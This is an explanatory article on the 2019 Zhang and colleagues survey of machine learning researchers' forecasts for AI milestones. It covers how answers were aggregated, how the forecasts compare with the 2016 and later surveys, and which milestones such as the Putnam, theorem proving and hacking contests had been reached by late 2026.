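# Milestone forecasts in the 2019 survey of machine learning researchers by Zhang and colleagues

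## How the survey turned researchers' answers into dates

Surveys of experts are one of the main tools for estimating when artificial intelligence (AI) will acquire particular abilities. Some questions are about a distant and rather vague event, such as machines doing all human work. Others are about milestones, which are single concrete tasks, each with a written description, such as folding laundry or matching the best entrants in a mathematics contest. Milestones are less informative about the far future, but anyone can check later whether they have been reached.

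In late 2019 a group led by the political scientist Baobao Zhang put both kinds of question to machine learning researchers, who build programs that learn from data. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported the answers. Most of the seven authors worked on AI policy or international affairs, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

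The 2019 survey partly repeated one from 2016, in which Katja Grace and others asked a similar population when AI would reach 32 milestones. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the dates. Zhang and Allan Dafoe belonged to both teams. The 2019 team reused 18 of the 32 milestones to see whether researchers' expectations had changed in three years. They dropped the poker milestone because a program had beaten top players in July 2019.

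Zhang and colleagues also added milestones after consulting AI researchers, looking for tasks that were easy to understand and had a clear test of success. The paper's main text gives the number of additions as four, but its appendix describes and gives dates for five: winning a hacking contest, finding a serious software vulnerability, driving better than the median human, assembling an IKEA chair, and beating human speed records in open-world video games.

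### Who answered

The new respondents had all published at the 2018 meetings of two large machine learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS (formerly NIPS). The 2016 survey had drawn on the 2015 meetings of the same conferences, and 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted had responded. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to 2,652 authors between 16 September and 13 October and received 524 responses, a rate of 20%. A technical error had left some questions out of some of the questionnaires, so the team sent a corrected version, and a few of the "2019" answers therefore date from 10 to 14 March 2020.

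Of the 524 respondents, the team excluded 214 who had skipped the forecasting questions, 12 whose probabilities did not rise over time as they must, and 2 who had typed unintelligible text where a number belonged, leaving 296. Each respondent dated only three milestones, assigned at random, so each milestone received about 36 forecasts on average, from 25 for composing a Top 40 song to 45 for the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. In groups this small, one or two unusual respondents can noticeably change the result.

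Separately, the team wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of these, 84 replied and 41 gave usable milestone forecasts. They saw the same milestones as in 2016, so each person's earlier and later forecasts can be compared, but most milestones have fewer than ten such pairs.

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), a second paper from the same survey, reports that the survey contacted 3,030 people and had a 17% response rate. That count includes the 2016 respondents, but even so the two papers' figures do not match exactly. The questionnaire took a median of 17.4 minutes, and one in ten respondents won a $250 gift card.

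Compared with a sample of non-respondents, the respondents were more often PhD students (33% against 20%), more often worked in academia (80% against 68%), and had fewer citations. Zhang and colleagues found no worrying bias in these differences. Another limit, which a higher response rate would not fix, is that the survey drew on people who publish at two machine learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS. These researchers may know a lot about image recognition but little about robot hands, yet the survey's milestones include tasks involving laundry, LEGO and flat-pack furniture.

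### Two ways of asking, and a stricter test

Both surveys describe the laundry milestone as folding laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The 2019 survey had two forms of the question, and each respondent saw one.

For the fixed-probabilities question, respondents estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. Nineteen people answered this form for laundry, with median answers of 3, 10 and 15 years. For the fixed-years question, respondents estimated the chance of reaching the milestone within 1, 5 and 10 years. Seventeen people answered this form for laundry, with median answers of 5%, 50% and 80%.

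Logically, answers to both forms are points on the same line, which rises from no chance to certainty, but people answer the two forms differently. The median answers put the even chance for laundry at ten years in one form and at five in the other. The averages are closer together, and medians can vary widely with fewer than twenty people. Grace and colleagues had found such effects in all their prediction questions in 2016. They knew of no good evidence on which form gives more accurate forecasts, so they used both and averaged the results. Zhang and colleagues also pooled the two.

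The fixed-years question asked about 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016, but about 1, 5 and 10 years in 2019. The questionnaire in *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, confirms the 2016 intervals. Grace and colleagues' text has 25 in place of 20, apparently by mistake. For the Putnam milestone, the median probabilities at the three intervals were 5%, 20% and 50% in both surveys, even though the intervals had changed. We would expect this if some respondents entered a plausible low, middling and high number regardless of the dates. That can't fully explain the results, because the fixed-probabilities question used 10%, 50% and 90% in both surveys, and its median wait for an even chance of the Putnam milestone still fell from 35 years to 12.5. The other milestones don't repeat the pattern so neatly either. Still, some of the movement between the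 surveys may come from the changed time horizons.

A larger change concerned what counted as reaching a milestone. The 2016 survey asked when a task would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it "in less than a year if they chose to". Respondents had to ignore whether any lab would choose to, so a robot that nobody had built could still meet the definition, and an outsider would have had no way of knowing that it did. The 2019 survey asked instead when the milestone would be "achieved and made public". Zhang and colleagues made this change so that forecasts could be checked more objectively.

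The new test is harder to meet, because a lab must be able to do the task, decide to do it and then announce it. If the 2019 date for a milestone is later than the 2016 date, researchers may have become more pessimistic, or they may only have added the time between a task becoming possible and somebody doing it. If the 2019 date is earlier despite the harder test, Zhang and colleagues conclude that beliefs have certainly changed. "Certainly" seems a little strong to me, because the groups were small and were asked with different year anchors, but the direction of the argument is sound.

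Several descriptions changed along with the test. Two milestones became harder: the song now has to reach the US Top 40 rather than just be good enough to reach it, and the history essay changed from a high school essay to a ten-page paper for a college class. The LEGO milestone became easier because the 2019 wording allows specialised robotics hardware, which the 2016 wording ruled out.

### From three answers to a curve

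Zhang and colleagues turned each person's three numbers per milestone into a continuous curve that gives a probability for every date. One reason is that a curve treats near misses more fairly. If someone thinks an event likely by 7 July and it happens on 14 July, a yes-or-no score for 7 July treats the forecast as simply wrong. Curves also make answers to the two forms of the question comparable. A person asked for years who answers 3, 10 and 15 has given the points (3 years, 10%), (10 years, 50%) and (15 years, 90%). A person asked for probabilities who answers 5%, 50% and 80% has given (1 year, 5%), (5 years, 50%) and (10 years, 80%).

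Both surveys used the gamma distribution for the curve. It gives the probability that the milestone has happened by t years from now as

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve end at 100%. Two numbers fix everything else. The scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis, so that doubling θ doubles every date. The shape k governs how the probability builds up. With k = 1 the milestone is equally likely to arrive in any year, given that it has not arrived yet. With a larger k very little happens at first, and then most of the probability arrives within a fairly narrow stretch of years around the average, which is k × θ.

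A curve with two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass through three points exactly, so the fit uses least squares, which chooses the k and θ that make the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers as small as possible. In *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief*, Tidwell (2017) found that a few judgments per person, like the three used here, are enough to model accurate forecasts over time.

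The gamma curve always climbs to 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view of a respondent who thinks AI may never write a bestseller. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their question about human-level machine intelligence, and warn against relying on the far end of the curves.

### Combining the curves

The remaining step is to combine thirty or forty curves into one. The mean-probabilities method averages everyone's probability for each future year. Grace and colleagues used it in 2016, and Zhang and colleagues committed to it in their preregistered analysis plan. They departed from that plan for their main results, which use the median-parameters method. This method takes the median of all the shapes and, separately, the median of all the scales, and draws the gamma curve with those two values.

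An invented example with three people shows how much the methods' results can differ. The last column gives each curve's probability that the milestone is reached within 9.5 years.

| | Shape k | Scale θ | Years to 10% | Years to 50% | Years to 90% | Chance within 9.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 12 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 27.6 | 55% |
| Ben | 6 | 1 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 9.3 | 91% |
| Chloe | 5 | 5 | 12.2 | 23.4 | 40.0 | 4% |
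| Median parameters | 5 | 5 | 12.2 | 23.4 | 40.0 | 4% |
| Mean probabilities | – | – | 3.0 | 9.5 | 32 | 50% |

The shapes are 1, 5 and 6 and the scales are 1, 5 and 12, so both medians are 5. The median-parameters method therefore returns Chloe's curve, which reaches a 50% chance at 23.4 years, although Ana and Ben both expect the milestone within nine years. Averaging the probabilities instead gives about 9.5 years, when the three individual probabilities are 55%, 91% and 4%, for an average of 50%.

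Taking the median of each parameter separately gives Chloe's answer because she is in the middle on both, even though she is the most pessimistic of the three about the date. Ana combines the lowest shape with the highest scale, and Ben does the reverse. Real answers are likely to show such trade-offs, since many pairs of k and θ lead to similar dates. Separate medians therefore protect the result against extreme parameters, but not necessarily against extreme dates.

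Why prefer it, then? Zhang and colleagues give several reasons. They cite evidence, Tidwell's dissertation included, that the method produces more accurate forecasts, and they note that it is simpler to compute. It is also less sensitive to outliers, of which the survey had some spectacular ones: one respondent put the 90% point for proving publishable mathematical theorems 60,000 years away. (Averaging probabilities limits the harm here too, since one person in forty can lower the average by at most 2.5 percentage points.)

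Their last reason is that averaging pulls forecasts towards the middle. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that probabilities stop at 0% and 100%, so a person whose considered view is 98% can err much further downwards than upwards. Random errors near the ends therefore push the average towards 50%, but the median forecast avoids this problem. The 2014 argument is about the median of people's probabilities, however, and the survey's method uses the median of fitted shapes and scales, so the argument supports the method only by analogy.

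The two methods also treat disagreement differently. When people expect a milestone at very different times, averaging their curves produces a long, flat one, as in the table, where the combined curve rises from 10% in year 3 to 90% in year 32. The median-parameters method draws one gamma curve with a typical shape, which leaves out much of the disagreement. Its curves therefore tend to be steeper, and a steep curve doesn't mean that the researchers agreed. To show how much the result depends on who happened to answer, Zhang and colleagues redrew their sample of forecasters at random 10,000 times and recalculated the combined curve each time.

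A milestone's 50% year is the year in which the combined curve crosses one half. Zhang and colleagues published these years using both methods, and they recalculated the 2016 answers with the median-parameters method so that the two surveys could be compared. The choice of method moves the 50% year by around a decade for several milestones in the 2016 data.

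## How the 2019 dates compare with those of 2016

The 2019 survey produced a 50% year for 23 milestones, and 18 of them also have one from 2016. The table lists them in the order the new respondents expected them. The dates are decimal years from the median-parameters method, so 2030.6 means about August 2030. A minus sign marks a milestone whose date moved earlier. The last column shows the change under the mean-probabilities method.

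| Milestone | 50% year, 2016 survey | 50% year, 2019 survey | Change in years | Change by mean-probabilities method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020.6 | 2022.8 | +2.2 | +2.3 |
| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | 2033.7 | 2024.3 | −9.4 | −2.3 |
| Find a serious software vulnerability | – | 2024.8 | – | – |
| Read text aloud like a voice actor | 2025.8 | 2024.8 | −1.0 | −2.2 |
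| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2026.6 | 2024.9 | −1.7 | +0.7 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2034.8 | 2025.4 | −9.4 | −0.8 |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual person | 2024.4 | 2025.5 | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| Beat human speed records in open-world games | – | 2025.5 | – | – |
| Provide telephone banking | 2022.4 | 2025.9 | +3.5 | +1.5 |
| Fold laundry | 2024.1 | 2026.2 | +2.1 | +3.7 |
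| Write a history essay | 2025.3 | 2026.9 | +1.6 | +0.3 |
| Win a top hacking contest | – | 2027.9 | – | – |
| Write simple Python code from examples | 2031.4 | 2028.3 | −3.1 | +2.9 |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2035.3 | 2028.4 | −6.9 | +2.0 |
| Drive better than the median human | – | 2028.8 | – | – |
| Assemble an IKEA chair | – | 2028.9 | – | – |
| Explain moves in computer games | 2033.1 | 2029.3 | −3.8 | +0.4 |
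| Recognise an object after seeing one image | 2031.1 | 2030.5 | −0.6 | +2.1 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2059.9 | 2030.6 | −29.3 | −18.5 |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 2038.9 | 2031.2 | −7.7 | +0.1 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2058.8 | 2034.1 | −24.7 | −14.7 |
| Work out the equations of a virtual world | 2041.1 | 2034.6 | −6.5 | −0.5 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2056.0 | 2044.1 | −11.9 | −18.0 |

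The dates come from the supplement to Zhang and colleagues' paper, and each change is the difference between the 2016 and 2019 dates. The five milestones without a 2016 date were new in 2019. The paper gives the number of new milestones as four, probably because it leaves out the speed records, for which the supplement has a date but no raw answers.

The dates in the 2016 column also differ from those announced at the time, because Zhang and colleagues recalculated them. For example, Grace and colleagues originally announced 2026 for the history essay, and the recalculated date is 2025.3. For the bestseller, the original and recalculated dates are nine years apart.

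### Thirteen earlier dates, or seven

The paper's headline result for milestones is that 13 of the 18 shared milestones have earlier median-parameters dates in 2019 than in 2016. The date for the Putnam competition moved furthest, followed by those for the bestselling novel and theorem proving. The five dates that moved later did so by at most three and a half years. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent advances in language models may have changed researchers' expectations for the novel.

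With the mean-probabilities method, however, only 7 of the 18 milestones moved earlier and 11 moved later. This count is not in the paper but follows from the last column of the table. Switching to this method changes six milestones from earlier to later, and none the other way. The six are transcribing speech, writing Python, assembling LEGO, explaining game moves, recognising an object from one image, and composing a hit song. Mean-probabilities was also the method in the preregistered plan, so an analysis that followed the plan would have shown that most milestones moved later.

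Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the 2016 dates, on which the two methods differ by more than eight years for seven of the 18 milestones. They never differ by more than four years on the 2019 dates.

The 50% year for the Atari milestone moved from 2033.7 to 2024.3 by the median-parameters method, but only from 2025.3 to 2023.0 by the other method. In 2016, people who answered the fixed-probabilities question gave a median of ten years for an even chance, and people who answered the fixed-years question gave a median chance of 50% within ten years. Both answers imply a 50% year of 2026. The median-parameters method gives 2033.7 instead, presumably because it takes the medians of shape and scale separately and can produce a curve that fits few respondents' answers. Most of the nine-year shift therefore seems to come from how that method combines the answers.

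The same thing happened with grouping images of unfamiliar objects. The raw medians from 2016 were 4.5 years in one form of the question and a 50% chance within ten years in the other, yet the median-parameters method gives 2034.8. The method also reversed the order of the two mathematical milestones. In the raw answers to the fixed-probabilities question, the 2016 respondents expected AI to match the best Putnam entrants in 35 years and to prove publishable theorems in 50, but the median-parameters dates put the theorems first. The mean-probabilities dates look more trustworthy for counting how many milestones moved.

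Most of the 11 milestones with later dates moved only slightly. A little over three years passed between the surveys, so a milestone whose date moved two years later was still forecast to be fewer years away in 2019 than in 2016. Only the date for laundry moved later by more than the gap between the surveys.

### The three large shifts

The forecast dates for the Putnam competition, the bestseller and theorem proving all moved more than eleven years earlier under both methods. The shifts also appear in the raw answers to the fixed-probabilities question, which used the same probability levels in both surveys. The median wait for an even chance fell from 35 years to 12.5 for Putnam, from 50 to 20 for theorem proving and from 30 to 15 for the bestseller. If the forecast dates had not changed, each wait would have shrunk by just over three years, the time between the surveys.

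Each of those medians comes from only 15 to 22 people, whose answers vary widely. For the Putnam competition, the middle half of answers ran from 11 to 65 years in 2016 and from 8.5 to 50 years in 2019. The ranges overlap heavily, which makes the fall in the median less striking. The change is clearer for the novel, where the upper end of the middle half of answers fell from 50 years to 20.

### Did researchers change their minds?

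Zhang and colleagues argue that an earlier date under a stricter test shows a change in beliefs. This is true of one person who answers both questions carefully, because nobody can achieve and announce something before it is feasible. Someone who once said "feasible by 2060" and now says "achieved by 2031" has changed their mind. The argument is weaker for LEGO, where the new wording also made the task easier. A bigger problem is that the two surveys asked different people, and about half of them saw different year anchors.

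The effect of the anchors is visible in the raw data. Ten years is the only horizon that the fixed-years question had in both surveys, and the median chance within ten years rose for all 18 milestones. Some rise is natural, because ten years from 2019 reaches further than ten years from 2016. But for several milestones, people who answered the other form of the question had become more cautious:

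| Milestone | Median wait for an even chance, 2016 → 2019 | Median chance within ten years, 2016 → 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a history essay | 7 → 10 years | 25% → 85% |
| Provide telephone banking | 6 → 8 years | 40% → 90% |
| Fold laundry | 5.5 → 10 years | 55% → 80% |

One likely reason is that respondents tend to enter a low, a middling and a high number whatever the dates. Ten years was the nearest of the three horizons in 2016, so it would have drawn the low number, and the furthest in 2019, when it would have drawn the high one. The form of the question also mattered a great deal in 2016. Grace (2017) noted that, depending on the form, the median respondent thought either 16 or 28 of the 32 tasks more likely than not within ten years.

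The anchors can't explain the three large shifts, since those also appear in the form that didn't change. The change of respondents is harder to rule out as an explanation. If newcomers to the field were more optimistic, the dates would move earlier without anyone changing their mind. Researchers as a group would still have different beliefs, but only because the group's membership had changed.

### What the significance tests found

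Small groups also differ by chance, so Zhang and colleagues used randomisation tests. They pooled the forecasters from both surveys, split them at random into two groups and recalculated the combined curves, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of these random splits in which the two curves are at least as far apart as the real ones.

The team measured the distance between the curves in two main ways. The Wasserstein metric is the area between them, here from 2019 to 2119. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference in probability at any one date. These are the results for the five milestones that matter most here:

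| Milestone | p-value, area between curves | p-value, largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 0.0002 | 0.20 |
| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | 0.001 | 0.08 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 0.055 | 0.07 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Only the first three milestones are below the usual threshold of 0.05 on the area measure. Zhang and colleagues write that these results do not hold on the second measure, but in their table Putnam is below the threshold on that measure too.

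With 18 milestones, about one p-value would fall below 0.05 by chance alone. The Holm method corrects for this by requiring smaller p-values when there are many tests. After this correction to the published figures, only image grouping and Atari remain significant on the area measure, and no milestone does on the other measure.

The nine-year shifts for these two milestones mostly disappear under the mean-probabilities method. All of the tests use median-parameters curves, so they can show that the distance between two such curves is unlikely to be due to chance, but not that the 2016 curve was in the right place. Putnam has the best overall support of any milestone. Its shift is large under both methods, appears in the raw medians and has a low p-value on both measures, although it is not significant after the correction.

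Zhang and colleagues also combined the 18 tests into one. The combined p-value is 0.003, 0.003 or 0.066 on the area measure, depending on the formula, and between 0.17 and 0.55 on the largest-difference measure. They call this inconclusive, which seems right. They also report no significant change in how confident the forecasts were. They tested this using the spread of answers to the fixed-probabilities question. The spread was significantly larger in 2019 when measured from the mean rather than the median, but a few answers in the thousands of years could be enough to cause that.

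### People who answered twice

Only the recontacted respondents' answers can show whether individuals changed their minds, but very few of these people answered for each milestone: ten for translation, eight for Angry Birds, two each for Putnam and theorem proving, and one for the bestseller. One of the two Putnam respondents moved the date for a 50% chance from 200 years away in 2016 to 5 years away in 2019. The bestseller respondent moved it later, from 50 years away to 70.

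Combined dates from such small groups are close to meaningless. For grouping images, the 2019 answers of two people give a 50% year of 2404 by one method and 2033 by the other. For the equations of a virtual world, the combined date from five people moved 12 years earlier by one method and 22 years later by the other. Results from the somewhat larger groups depend less on the method. By either method, the date for translation moved five or six years later, and the date for the history essay, which seven people answered, moved almost nine years later.

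Zhang and colleagues tested all the milestones together and found no significant shift (p = 0.68 on the area measure and 0.63 on the other). They then compared each person's raw 2016 and 2019 answers to the fixed-probabilities question. Across the 174 pairs of answers, the 2019 timelines were longer (p = 0.04).

The stricter test alone could have lengthened the timelines, so these answers don't show that people had become more pessimistic. But they don't suggest that individual researchers were becoming more optimistic either. The earlier dates may have come partly from new respondents, though a sample of forty-one is too small to be sure.

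### Milestones and human-level AI

Zhang and colleagues also asked about human-level machine intelligence, defined as machines being able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The 2019 respondents' 50% year for this was 2060, compared with 2058 in the 2016 survey, which used a somewhat more demanding definition. This long-range forecast hardly changed, although the dates for some milestones moved by decades.

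The survey also found no clear link between a person's milestone forecasts and their forecast for human-level AI. Zhang and colleagues compared 782 milestone forecasts by 266 people with the same people's dates for human-level AI. A person who expected to wait twice as long for human-level AI expected to wait only about 5% longer for the milestones, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.70). The margin of error runs from roughly 15% shorter to 30% longer, so the survey may have been too small to detect a moderate link. Even so, someone's optimism about milestones such as laundry or Angry Birds is a poor guide to when they expect human-level AI.

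### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023, and went back to asking when tasks would be feasible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports both rounds, using the mean-probabilities method. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents and about 250 forecasts per task, several times as many as in 2019. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for 21 of 32 tasks moved earlier, and the average shift across all 32 was one year earlier. In the fixed-probabilities answers, the forecast for the bestseller moved about six years closer, while the one for theorem proving did not change.

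Compared with 2016, however, forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later and only 3 had moved earlier, almost the reverse of the 2019 headline result. The 18 are probably the tasks in the original 2016 paper, which differ slightly from those Zhang and colleagues reused. Some of the moves to later dates were unavoidable, because the survey kept every old task, even those its authors might consider already achieved, and asked how many years away each one was. The forecast for a task that the 2016 respondents had expected before 2023, such as winning at Angry Birds, could therefore only move later.

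In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable with the 2016 or 2022 results, because Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions and small changes of wording can have large effects. For the milestones, the changes included the stricter test and the new year anchors. In 2022, AI Impacts also recontacted people who had answered in 2016 or 2019 and included some questions that matched the 2019 ones, but its page on the survey gives no separate results for this group. The latest round in the 2025 paper is from October 2023.

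## What has been reached in mathematics, programming, hacking and games

Zhang and colleagues were the first to check their own milestones, and counted one from the 2019 survey as reached by 1 January 2022, beating professional testers at Atari games. They estimated how many the forecasts implied by running 10,000 simulations, using each milestone's probability for that date from its combined curve. An average of 1.65 milestones were reached in the simulations, with a 95% range of 0 to 4. The same method gave an average of 3.92 for the 2016 forecasts, compared with two actually reached, Atari and poker. Neither difference is statistically significant, but a significant result was very unlikely with so few events.

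They also said that AI might already be able to do several of the language tasks, but as far as they knew, nobody had tried recent models on those exact tasks. Many of the verdicts below have the same problem.

### Two gradings of the 2016 forecasts

In early 2023 the researcher Patrick Levermore (2023) graded all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey. He judged that 10 had been achieved, give or take a few, while the forecasts implied about 9. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

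The forecasts scored 0.21, revised from 0.19 after Levermore changed two verdicts. If every predicted wait had been 1.5 times as long, the score would have been about 0.27, and if every wait had been shortened by the same factor, it would have been 0.29. Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well.

That may be a little generous. Someone who knew only that about nine of the 32 tasks would be achieved, and gave each one the same 29% chance, would have scored about 0.22. The experts knew something about the order, since shuffling their forecasts among the tasks gave a worse score of 0.31. But their forecasts for individual tasks were barely more accurate than giving every task a 29% chance. Levermore's method was somewhat unfair to them, because it rounded any probability between 10% and 50% down to 10%.

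The writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the same 32 tasks and disagreed with Levermore about only one, the history essay. The two had compared notes, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent gradings would be. Alexander was impressed by the 2016 forecasts but much less by those of 2022. Nine milestones had happened by the time he wrote, all earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and some before their survey began.

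People disputed several individual verdicts. DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat 99.8% of StarCraft players, but not the very best, so Levermore changed that task to unmet. He also changed the task of explaining game moves to met. People disagreed about whether speech transcription had to match a typical person or a professional, and about whether a model that had seen thousands of sorting programs in training could pass a test of writing one.

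This section uses three verdicts because a plain yes or no would hide these disagreements. A milestone is *met as worded* if a public result satisfies every clause of its 2019 description. It is *shown but not tested as worded* if AI appears able to do the task but no public result satisfies every clause. It is *not met* if there is no public evidence by December 2026 that AI can do the task as described.

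### The Putnam competition

The milestone is to "perform as well as the best human entrants" in the Putnam, and its 50% year was 2030.6. Entrants have six hours to solve twelve problems worth ten points each. The Mathematical Association of America, which runs the contest, reports in *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) that the median score in December 2025 was 2 out of 120 and the best was 110. The best score in 2024 was 90.

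AI results on the 2024 Putnam exam improved quickly during 2025. Bieganowski, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Putnam-like dataset summary*, examined 576 AI solutions to 96 new problems written in the style of the contest. Leading models did well on these but noticeably worse on the actual 2024 exam. Two months later, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, reported a score of 118 points on that exam, 28 more than the best human. Their model used a lot of computation per problem, and the questions had been public for almost a year.

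The 2025 Putnam exam gave a cleaner test, because AI systems attempted it as soon as it appeared. Axiom Math's AxiomProver system writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Zhao (2026), in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, reports that it had solved eight of the twelve problems by the end of the contest and solved the other four over the following days. Eight problems are worth at most 80 points, well short of 110, while all twelve are worth 120.

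A smaller model, Nomos 1, scored 87. VentureBeat's *Nous Research just released Nomos 1* reports that the model's makers said this score would have placed it second in the 2024 contest. But the score appears to be from the 2025 exam, on which the best human scored 23 points higher.

The verdict therefore depends on whether the six-hour limit counts. The description doesn't mention a time limit, so the milestone as worded was met in December 2025, four and a half years before the 50% year. Someone who thinks "in the competition" includes the time limit would want a faster result than AxiomProver's. The next contest is on 5 December 2026, so it has no human scores to compare with yet.

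### Proving publishable theorems

The milestone that respondents expected last requires AI to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal, "including generating the theorems to prove". Its 50% year was 2044.1. Of the twenty people who answered the fixed-probabilities question about it, the most optimistic gave it a 50% chance by 2027, eight years after the survey.

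Theorems proved with AI now include two that any top journal of 2019 would have wanted. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. Scott Aaronson (2026) describes it in *The Mathocalypse*. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's AI model, Claude. The community that maintains Lean certified the proof the next day, as it reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

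The "routinely" condition also looks met, or nearly met. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release contained hundreds of AI-generated results. Not all of them need to meet a top journal's standard for "routinely" to apply.

"Autonomously" is harder to judge, because people helped to differing degrees. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a collaboration, at least at first, with Alpöge guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A startup's research system came closer to working independently when it proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding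 Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) in The Quantum Insider.

The last clause is the main obstacle. Human mathematicians had written down all three of these statements long before AI proved them, so the AI did not have to decide what was worth proving. The closest exception is a result on how quickly computers can multiply large matrices, where people posed the question but AI came up with the theorem. Many researchers expected the exponent that measures this to be 2, but OpenAI's AI-generated proof gives 9/4, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

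The milestone is arguably met if answering an open question counts as generating a theorem. But the more natural reading is that AI should also routinely come up with new statements that mathematicians find interesting, and none of these results tests that. The verdict is therefore "shown but not tested as worded", about seventeen years before the year by which the survey forecast a 50% chance of reaching the milestone.

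### Finding vulnerabilities and winning at DEF CON

The two hacking milestones have very different standards. One requires only that a machine learning system find one serious vulnerability in widely used software, mainly by reading the code. Its 50% year was 2024.8, or about mid-October 2024.

The forecast was almost exactly right. On 1 November 2024, Google's Big Sleep team announced in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that its AI agent had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a database program used in most phones and web browsers. The team had reported the flaw in early October to SQLite's developers, who fixed it before it reached an official release.

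A discovery from May 2025 is not open to the objections that a flaw in unreleased code endangered nobody or that the agent could run programs as well as read them. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), security researcher Sean Heelan describes giving OpenAI's o3 model part of the source code of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The model found a previously unknown vulnerability by reading the code. The milestone was met as worded by May 2025 at the latest, and probably in 2024.

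The other milestone requires a fully autonomous system to beat the best human team in the final of DEF CON's Capture the Flag contest, where teams break into each other's programs while defending their own. The forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2027.9. In 2016 a program called Mayhem, which had just won a machines-only contest, entered the human final and came last. In 2025 a human team, Maple Mallard Magistrates, won the final.

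AI has become much better at attacking computer systems since then. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. They had no human help, but a setup error had given them extra access, and nobody was defending the network, whereas skilled opponents would fight back at DEF CON.

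The human team must also not be "making substantial use of AI tools", a sensible condition in 2019 that becomes harder to meet as such tools spread among hackers. A machine's win over a team of experts with AI assistants wouldn't count, even though it would be more impressive than what the milestone requires. Going by the finals up to 2025, the milestone has not been met.

### Angry Birds

Angry Birds is a game in which players use a catapult to fire birds at towers and destroy the pigs inside. Researchers have run an annual contest for programs that play it, followed by a match against people. To reach the milestone, AI has to outperform the best human players in that match. Respondents to both surveys expected this milestone to be reached first. The 50% year in the 2019 survey was 2022.8, and people who answered the fixed-years question gave a median chance of 90% within five years.

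The Angry Birds milestone hasn't been reached. Humans remained unbeaten in the 2017 competition, where computer scientist Sebastian Rudolph achieved the top human score, according to TU Dresden's *Sebastian Rudolph wins Angry Birds competition at AI conference*. In 2018 the program Eagle's Wing beat BamBirds, a program built by students, in the final between machines. The University of Bamberg's *BamBirds Flying High*, written by the losing side before the match against humans, calls beating the best human "even tougher".

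Little had changed by late 2022. *Angry AI Birds* (2022), a blog post, quotes the organisers as saying that even among the best programs "none of them comes close to good human players". No public contest result from 2023 to 2026 seems to overturn this. Alexander found that Angry Birds was the only 2016 milestone to fall outside the experts' 90% range.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that nobody with enough resources may have tried to build an AI that beats people at Angry Birds. They note that academic groups, which usually have less computing power than companies, had won the contest in most years. Beating people at Angry Birds would also bring a large company less attention than winning at Go or StarCraft.

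The organisers thought the task itself was hard. The programs face levels they have never seen, so they can't master them by practising beforehand. Each shot also changes the structure that the next bird will hit, so planning ahead helps, but most programs only looked for a good shot with the current bird. Deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI, did especially badly, and by December 2022 no program based on it had reached the semi-finals.

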